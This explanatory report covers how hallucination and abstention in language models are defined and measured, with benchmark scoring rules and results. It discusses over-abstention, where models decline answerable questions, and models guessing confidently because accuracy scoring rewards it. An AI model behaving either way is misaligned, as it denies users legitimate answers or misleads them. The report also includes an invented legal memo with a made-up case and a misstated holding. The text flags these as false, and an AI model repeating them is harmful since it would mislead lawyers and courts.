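# Measuring hallucination and abstention in language models, and whether less fabrication makes them reliable for professional work

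## What hallucination and abstention mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can write a fluent but false sentence, which is usually called hallucination. It can also decline to answer when it has no good basis for an answer, which is called abstention. Research papers and advertisements for legal software use both words in varying senses, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which sense its publisher meant.

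The following paragraph is an invented example of what a model might draft for a lawyer whose bankrupt client wants a discharge, the court order that frees a debtor from most debts. A creditor has filed a complaint to block the discharge.

> The creditor filed its complaint on June 15, six weeks too late. The notice in our client's file set the first meeting of creditors for March 5, so the sixty days for objecting ran out on May 4. That deadline is jurisdictional, and the court must enforce it even if the debtor never raises it. *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443 (2004). A judge cannot extend it, even when the creditor asks in time. The court of appeals dismissed a late complaint on the same facts in *In re Ostrander-Pell*, 611 F.4th 902 (9th Cir. 2025).

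*In re Ostrander-Pell* does not exist. *Kontrick v. Ryan* is a real case, but in it the Supreme Court held that this kind of deadline is not jurisdictional. The sentence about extensions has no citation and is false, since a bankruptcy judge may extend the time for cause if the creditor asks before the deadline passes. The date is wrong because of a misreading of the notice. The sixty days run from the date set for the creditors' meeting, April 9, and not from March 5, the day the bankruptcy began. They ended on June 8, so the complaint was one week late, not six.

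Suppose the paragraph also omits a decision by the same court of appeals that binds the trial judge. The decision allows a creditor to file late if the court's own notice gave the wrong deadline, and this creditor received such a notice. That would probably settle the dispute against the client.

How many of these five faults are hallucinations depends on the definition. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, found that vendors used the word in incompatible ways. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to reserve it for invented cases, statutes and regulations, which would include only *Ostrander-Pell*. Another applied it to answers that sound plausible but are completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, a test the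 *Kontrick* citation would pass.

Magesh and colleagues define a hallucination as a response that is either incorrect or misgrounded. They first code each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and any factual inaccuracy makes it incorrect. They then check the citations in the correct responses. A correct response is grounded if its key propositions cite valid and relevant legal documents, ungrounded if those propositions have no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source does not support them. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is true, but it is misgrounded if it cites the unrelated case *Miranda v. Arizona*. A reader can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read the cited source to catch misgrounding. A later section covers how often legal tools misground their responses.

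The omission is not a hallucination under this definition. Magesh and colleagues code an answer as correct if what it says is right, even if it does not fully address the question. If everything in the invented paragraph were fixed except the missing decision, they would code it as accurate, though the client would probably still lose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats leaving out information as one alternative to hallucinating.

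Of the common definitions of hallucination, Merriam-Webster's comes closest to covering omissions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes it as a "plausible but false or misleading response". A memo that leaves out the controlling case is misleading, but a grader who marks only false statements would miss the omission, so in practice omissions need their own name and test. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of the errors a model can make. Spelling mistakes and weak arguments built on accurate citations are errors too, but not hallucinations.

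### Truth and support

A closed-book question is one the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. A grounded answer is supposed to rest on documents that the user supplied or the system found. Most legal research tools try to produce grounded answers through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with the year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided. A closed-book model has to recall the year, and for a more obscure case it might produce a plausible but wrong one, whereas a retrieval system looks up the case and gives the model the record.

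A model's answer can be false but supported by its training data, or true but unsupported by the document it was given. The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both cases with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer "Tokyo, 2021" when asked for the latest Games. By late 2024 that answer is false, but the training data supports it. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true of the world but misreports the document.

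Bang and colleagues conclude that hallucination should mean inconsistency with the training data or the input, and that plain factual error is a separate problem. By this definition, the Paris answer is a hallucination but the Tokyo answer is not. They separate the two problems partly because they have different fixes. Abstaining when unsure reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge, while supplying newer documents corrects out-of-date facts. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, likewise counts a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, because the model reached it by a faulty process.

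This standard is awkward for law because training data contains plenty of law that is no longer valid. Magesh and colleagues describe a research tool that presented the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current, relying on a real decision that describes *Casey*, even though the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. They call this a hallucination, but it would probably not count as one under Bang and colleagues' definition, because the source supports it. The standard is also hard to apply because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues address this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on.

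The table shows, for three of these definitions, whether each fault in the invented paragraph would be a hallucination if it were the only fault.

| Fault | Invented authorities only | Magesh and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ostrander-Pell* does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Kontrick* cited for the opposite of its holding | No | Yes | Yes, unless the training data has the same error |
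| False rule on extensions, no citation | No | Yes | Yes, unless the training data has the same error |
| Wrong date taken from the notice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Binding decision left out | No | No | No |

Descriptions of benchmarks often use two further pairs of terms. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, uses "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source document, as the misread date does, and "extrinsic" for added content that nobody can verify against that document. Bang and colleagues, though, use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. The survey's other pair is "factuality", which means agreement with real-world facts, and "faithfulness", which means agreement with the input and the user's instructions. *How Do Uncertainty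 Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. For instance, RAGTruth marks unsupported words in text that a model wrote from retrieved passages, while the new HalluLens tasks test what a model does without retrieved passages, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

### Hallucination or confabulation

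In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major research venues between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

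Some of the disagreement is about the metaphor. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for incorrect details that a person produces without realising they are wrong, often after memory loss or brain injury, though they concede that fewer people know the word. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation", but not for errors that a model picked up from false training data, where they regard the model as misinformed. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that both words come from psychiatry and humanise the software, and that many researchers use them interchangeably.

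The technical definitions of confabulation are harder to reconcile. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues limit the word to nearly the opposite, errors that persist through every rewording of the question, every change of instruction and every sampling setting. If any of these recovers the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. By this definition, the sotorasib error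 is a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation.

Kim and colleagues draw the line there because an error that comes and goes suggests that the model has the right information, so a simple change of prompt may fix it. An error that never goes away probably needs outside knowledge or retraining. The label does depend on how many rewordings the tester tried, since one more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The distinction matters to someone repairing a model, but much less to the lawyer holding the draft, because *Ostrander-Pell* is missing from the law reports whether or not the model would invent it again.

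From here on, hallucination means a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Confabulation means the same thing, except where a named study defines it more narrowly. The requirement for support applies only to grounded answers, because closed-book answers have no sources to check. A true, supported statement without a citation is incomplete rather than hallucinated. An omission leaves out something the reader needed and is never a hallucination.

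### Declining, refusing and hedging

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn. All three answers are hallucinations, of a kind that Kalai and colleagues trace partly to tests that reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Other responses were possible:

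- "I don't know" is an abstention.
- "I can't share personal information about individuals" is a refusal on safety grounds, here privacy. The model might well hold the answer.
- "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" is a hedge, an answer with doubt attached.
- "Sometime in autumn" is a partial answer. It is true, and less than the question asked for.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, define the first two much as this list does. In a safety refusal, the model turns down a harmful or disallowed request even when it could comply. The model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, because evidence is missing, the question rests on a false premise or is too vague, or the model doesn't have the knowledge.

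*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as a scale from 0 (a full answer) to 1 (a full refusal). The position on the scale depends on three scores: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response fit human values. If any score is zero, the system abstains completely, and if all are one, it answers. In between, it can partially abstain, for example by saying "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". This definition makes sense for designing a chatbot, which needs one decision about whether to reply, but it works badly for measuring reliability, because a model's refusal to explain how to build a bomb is no evidence about whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge of bankruptcy law. In the rest of this report, abstention therefore excludes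 safety refusals.

Published figures often mix these categories. Magesh and colleagues use "refusal" for any failure to answer and for irrelevant answers. Kim and colleagues' "expressed uncertainty" includes both abstentions and hedged answers. Responses that both abstain and attempt an answer are difficult for every scheme to classify, so Lim and colleagues record separately whether each response abstains and whether it attempts an answer.

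Hedging also complicates the definition of hallucination. A hedged statement can still be wrong, but the model has not presented it as fact. The hedge may cover only part of the claim, though. "*Ostrander-Pell* may support dismissal" expresses doubt about what the case supports but still asserts that the case exists.

The drawback of abstention is that the user gets no answer. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) compares abstention to a physician referring a patient to a specialist when the evidence is insufficient, which is a responsible decision rather than a failure of care. That seems right, although a model that abstained on every question would be of little use.

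A model can decline sensibly only if some signal separates its good answers from its bad ones. One candidate is its stated confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right. If a model answers a hundred questions and says it is 80% sure of each, it is well calibrated at that level if about eighty are right, and overconfident if only fifty are. Even the well-calibrated model gets about twenty answers wrong, and its calibration doesn't show which ones. A confidence cut-off can also be used without calibration. Şenol's method lets a model answer only when its average self-assigned score reaches a set level, such as 0.90, and Şenol states that this number is an adjustable setting, not a calibrated probability of being right.

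### Judges, rubrics and agents

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge instructions from AbstentionBench, a benchmark for abstention. The abstention prompt contains the question, the reference answers, a label for whether the model should abstain, and the model's answer. The judge must output one word, yes or no, for whether the model abstained. A separate prompt calls for "correct" or "incorrect". The label in the abstention prompt might bias the judge's classification because it gives the expected behaviour.

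A grading rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a judge model checks one at a time. For the bankruptcy memo, it might include "gives June 8 as the deadline" and "cites the decision on misleading notices". The second criterion would catch the omission that a count of false statements misses, but only if whoever wrote the rubric knew about the decision.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can search a database, open files and revise a draft over many steps. A sub-agent is a separate run of a model that a main agent starts to do one part of the work, such as checking every citation in a memo. A citation-checking sub-agent with access to a case-law database has a fair chance of exposing *Ostrander-Pell*, but it is unlikely to find the missing decision unless its instructions include a search for contrary authority.

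## Scoring right, wrong and withheld answers

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Abstentions and wrong answers both score zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that models therefore score higher by guessing than by abstaining, and that they keep hallucinating partly because their developers compete on these tests.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

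Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Both answer 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first model abstains, while the second picks at random and gets about 10 right and 30 wrong. The first model's accuracy is 60% and the second's is about 70%, but the second scores higher only because of guesses that also gave its user about 30 wrong answers.

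Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else, including abstaining, scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, however little the test-taker knows. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove this result for every test that grades answers as 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

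Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, where a model's software fix either passes a set of checks or fails. The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model rate responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a "fair" response that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding specialised hallucination tests will not help much while the best-known tests favour guessing, so they propose changing how those tests are scored. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, describes their paper as a call to rescore the benchmarks that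 dominate leaderboards and to audit models at several stated confidence levels.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

The new scoring would come with an instruction attached to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then:

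p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% case, but their formula gives 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct gains 0.2 points on average when the penalty is 3 and loses 1 point on average when the penalty is 9. In the multiple-choice example, a penalty of 1 lowers the guessing model's score from 70 to 40, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

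Ravikumar traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input, and some national exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should appear in the question and that mainstream benchmarks should adopt the rule. If the penalty isn't stated, models can't adjust to it, but its size still affects whether a cautious model outranks one that answers freely. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do well at every setting by withholding more answers as the threshold rises. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At 90%, at least nine in ten of the answers the model gives should be right.

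Using one penalty for all mistakes is still crude, because a wrong filing deadline does more harm than a wrong middle initial. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but that harm varies too much with the problem, the application and the user for a general benchmark to account for it.

### Does scoring cause hallucination?

Under accuracy scoring, a model gets a higher expected score by guessing than by withholding an answer. There are several reasons to doubt that this causes much of the hallucination in deployed models.

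Language models produce false statements before any benchmark is used. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their proof uses the model's own probabilities to sort a collection of statements into true and false. Half are true statements from the training text, and half are random but plausible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is roughly at least twice its error rate when it sorts. It cannot reliably sort facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The scoring argument explains why hallucinations survive the next stage, post-training, in which developers try to remove them.

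Kalai and colleagues also reject the objection that hallucination is inevitable and that scoring therefore can't matter much. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. Their lower bound applies to models that match the statistics of their training text, which this program does not do. The program would be of little use as an assistant, but it shows that a system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. A theorem from Bastounis and colleagues (2024), which Ravikumar discusses, supports the same conclusion. It shows that any system that always answers, and answers consistently when someone rewords the question, must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. The theorem leaves open the possibility that a system with a built-in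 way of saying "I don't know" could avoid this.

The objection Ravikumar takes most seriously is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through honesty training, without leaderboard reform. Ravikumar replies that the improvement is partial, citing AbstentionBench's finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence that better scoring is necessary, but it does suggest that training for right answers can undo some of the gains from honesty training.

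Direct evidence that scoring shapes behaviour is also limited. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. The chart fits their account, but there are other possible explanations, such as human raters preferring confident answers. An experiment by Yin and colleagues (2026), which Ravikumar describes, is more direct evidence. When they trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded correct results, it became more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training involved no tools. But prompting a model to reason, with no new training, had a similar effect, so the reward cannot be the whole cause. The incentive to guess is real, but nobody has measured how much of today's hallucination it accounts for.

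### AA-Omniscience

The best-known closed-book test that penalises wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, a draft question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so it was revised to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

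The instructions tell models to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model then places each answer in one of four categories. Jackson and colleagues illustrate these with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place:

| Grade | Example answer | Effect on net score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | +1 |
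| Partially correct | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | −1 |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | 0 |

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted answers, the three main measures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. It uses Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. This doesn't quite match the instructions, because a model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would withhold many answers that would have raised its score.

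The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and withheld answers. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate can rise when a model improves. A model with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 withheld answers has a rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 30 of the withheld questions and still gets the same 10 wrong, its rate rises to 50%.

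When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was more accurate (39% against 36%) but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis wrote in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that high knowledge did not guarantee low hallucination. Jackson and colleagues point out as a weakness of their own metric that a model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

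OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) had already separated wrong answers from withheld ones. Ravikumar re-scored its published results for eight models, subtracting one point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place on accuracy to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5% of the questions right but attempted only a quarter of them. All eight models scored below zero.

### The October 2026 revision

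Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. The company removed questions that leading models had largely mastered, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge model.

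The old and new scores are not comparable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answered 4,000 of the original 6,000 questions correctly and 1,500 incorrectly, and withheld an answer on 500. Its accuracy was 67% and its net score 42. If 2,000 questions that every model got right are removed, its accuracy falls to 50% and its net score to 12.5, although the model is unchanged. Its hallucination rate stays at 75%, because that rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, and none of those were removed. In the real revision, the hallucination rates are not comparable either, because the questions that Artificial Analysis added could be harder or easier to guess at, and a new judge may distinguish partial from wrong answers differently.

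Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, warns that most models score lower on the new version for this reason. It also compares scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models at launch, the average difference was 0.2 points, so the public questions are a fair sample for anyone who wants to run the test. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public set.

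### Two models compared

On the current board, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so about 12 in every 100 answers are wrong and about 9 are partial or withheld. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among those that were not fully correct, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

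The model with a 57% hallucination rate fully answered 91 questions and got about 13% of them wrong, so the 57% does not mean that most of what it writes is false. The share of wrong answers among the questions a model chose to answer is called selective risk. Coverage, the share of questions it chose to answer, is about 91%. Neither the 57% nor the 13% is an error rate for everyday use, because Artificial Analysis picks questions that are hard for leading models.

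Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the same board. On 100 questions, a cautious model with that rate and an accuracy of 50% would answer 50 correctly and 2 incorrectly (4% of the remaining 50), and withhold the rest. Its net score would be 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67, but its selective risk would be under 4%, since only 2 of its 52 answers would be wrong.

Whether Fable 5.2 or the cautious model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12k per hundred questions and the cautious model scores 50 − 2k. The scores are equal when k is 2.9, and the cautious model is the better choice when k is higher.

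| Cost of a wrong answer | Matching confidence threshold | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
| 2.9 | 74% | 44 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

Because the published scores are rounded, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.2. If a wrong answer does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2's answers are worse overall than no answers. For the cautious model, that threshold is 25 times. In legal work, the harm from a false statement that reaches a court could easily be more than 6.6 times the benefit of a correct one, though much depends on whether somebody checks it first.

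The calculation assumes no penalty for an abstention, although somebody then has to look up the answer. If each withheld or partial answer is penalised by a tenth of the credit for a right answer, the break-even point rises from 2.9 to about 3.3, because the cautious model leaves 48 questions open and Fable 5.2 only 9. The calculation also assumes that each model's behaviour is fixed. Fable 5.2 might withhold more answers if its instructions stated a penalty of 9, but the board does not test that.

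A low hallucination rate is also not enough to recommend a model. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the board, 8%, but it is tiny by current standards and probably knows few of the answers. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall Intelligence Index. By that formula, a model that abstained from every question would earn 5 of the 15 available points. Fable 5.2 earns about 10.0 and the cautious model 9.8, although the two would suit very different jobs.

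### More right answers and more wrong ones

Accuracy and hallucination rate can rise together, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and the highest it had recorded until then. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, that is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed at about 43. The nine-point rise in the hallucination rate looks much worse than 1.8 extra wrong answers, partly because the rate is a share of the questions not answered correctly, and the newer model had fewer of those. Still, the newer model is slightly worse on this test for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

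Anthropic's system card, which describes its tests of a new model, covers both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model without some added safety filters. In the card's closed-book tests, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On AA-Omniscience, it declined to answer only about 2% of the questions and did no better overall than Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 left 6.6% unattempted. Part of that gap may come from the filters, which pass flagged questions to an older Claude model.

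### What closed-book scores miss when a model can search

Jackson and colleagues argue that this applies even to lawyers, who seldom use a model without documents or search, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. A model with no knowledge of the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence". An overconfident model may also answer from memory when it should have searched.

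Access to search does not remove a model's incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when only correct answers earn credit, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds no convincing answer.

A closed-book score leaves out most of the errors a model can make when it answers from sources. The test supplies no documents, so it cannot show whether a model would misread the dates in a bankruptcy notice or cite a case that does not support its claim. Its questions have short, exact answers, so it cannot detect omissions. It also does not measure whether a model abstains when its search results are irrelevant or contradictory, which takes a different skill from recognizing a gap in memory.

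Search could also reverse the comparison between Fable 5.2 and the cautious model. The cautious model can identify gaps in its knowledge, so it can search for answers to many of its 48 open questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but good judgement about its limits may suit this kind of work. Fable 5.2 might also search to check some of its 12 wrong answers, but only if it is uncertain enough about them. However, its greater knowledge should help it choose search terms and spot bad sources. Only a test with search switched on can show which effect is larger.

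## Testing whether a model declines when it should

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that knew enough would never have to abstain. Professional work also raises questions that nobody could answer from the material at hand, and a model should decline those however much it knows. To test this, a benchmark must include both such questions and answerable ones.

### Writing questions that nobody can answer

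There are at least five ways to write such a question. The table applies them to the bankruptcy dispute from the first section. Each question is paired with an answerable version that differs from it as little as possible.

| Method | Should abstain | Answerable twin |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | What did *In re Ostrander-Pell* decide? | What did *Kontrick v. Ryan* decide? |
| False premise | Why did *Kontrick* hold that the deadline is jurisdictional? | Did *Kontrick* hold that the deadline is jurisdictional? |
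| Missing context | Was the June 15 complaint on time? (no notice supplied) | The same question, with the notice |
| Unknown answer | How will the judge rule next month? | How did the judge rule last month? (order supplied) |
| Conflicting evidence | When is the creditors' meeting? (two undated notices disagree) | The same question, with one notice marked as a correction |

A good response to a question with a false premise corrects the premise, and most scoring schemes count that as abstaining. One example question in the benchmark AbstentionBench is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, and the answer "Leopards don't have wings" counts as abstaining.

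Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made some of the missing-context questions in *AbstentionBench* by copying mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question. Questions made this way need checking, because some can still be answered without the deleted text. The team dropped one set of web searches after finding that many made sense without the accompanying text. Labels can also become outdated, because a question about an unsolved problem becomes answerable once somebody solves it. The benchmark's questions about recent events are unanswerable only for models whose training data ends before the answers changed in late 2024.

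AbstentionBench sorts its questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. It has no scenario for sources that contradict each other. A law firm that wants to test for that would probably have to write its own questions.

### Why answerable questions have to be mixed in

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 100% on a test made only of unanswerable questions. If the tester added an equal number of answerable ones, the program would get all of those wrong.

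Kirichenko and colleagues therefore report two rates. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. The program has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text, compares accuracy on the answerable and unanswerable halves of its test. A model that does well on answerable questions and badly on unanswerable ones abstains too little, and a model with the reverse pattern abstains too much.

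*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable. A question with a known answer counts as answerable even if the model being tested doesn't know it, so a sensible abstention looks like a mistake. To measure true over-abstention, where a model declines questions it could have answered, a tester can ask the declined answerable questions again without the option of declining and count how many the model gets right.

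### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Kirichenko and colleagues ran it on 20 models from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Of the questions they should have declined, models declined nearly all in one set of known unknowns and almost none in a set of medical questions that left out the patient's details. Among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), size made almost no difference to how often they declined such questions. The model that judged the responses agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample, so small gaps between models mean little.

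The best-known result is the 24% average fall in abstention after reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its working before it answers. That average came from two pairs of models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the same paper, letting the smaller reasoning model work for longer raised its accuracy, while its abstention stayed level or fell. The developers of Tülu 3 published a copy of their model after each stage of training, and abstention dropped after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify. The reasoning models' working often expressed doubt about missing information, but their final answers omitted that doubt. Results for o1 were mixed.

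Later studies mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions that had only ordinary instruction training, and attributed the reasoning models' weakness on unanswerable questions to their reasoning training.

The newest models differ far more than this suggests. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one option. One version of each question included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer. The table gives results for four of the models, with the shares of right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

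| Model | Answer present: abstained | Right | Wrong | Answer absent: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 34% | 3% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 45% | 19% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 56% | 38% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 58% | 42% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count all of Astra's abstentions in the first column as false because a right option was available. That seems too harsh, because Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong. It was right about 92% of the time when it did answer. If Astra knows about as much as Sol, roughly 23 of its 63 abstentions per hundred questions were over-abstention.

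When the right answer is removed from the options, a model should abstain on nearly every question it previously answered correctly. The last column shows that Astra's abstention rate rose by only 11 points, about a third of the possible 34. The average rise across all eight models was 5 points. Astra therefore seems to abstain mostly because it is unsure about the subject, and much less because it notices that every option is wrong.

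The study's combined scores also show that mixing in answerable questions does not always stop a test from rewarding constant abstention. A program that always abstained would score 0.50 on the study's overall accuracy measure, higher than seven of the eight models. Its F1 score, which combines precision with a stricter form of recall, would be 0.67, higher than all eight. Separate abstention rates for the answerable and unanswerable questions are much harder to misread. The questions warrant some caution because language models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample.

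### PhantomBench's invented terms

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names by cutting up real ones and recombining the pieces. This turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and produced legal terms such as "reversion nullius". They then searched for each candidate in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 31,001 of 109,573 that appeared at least once. A later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as possibly real, but leaving those out hardly changed the results.

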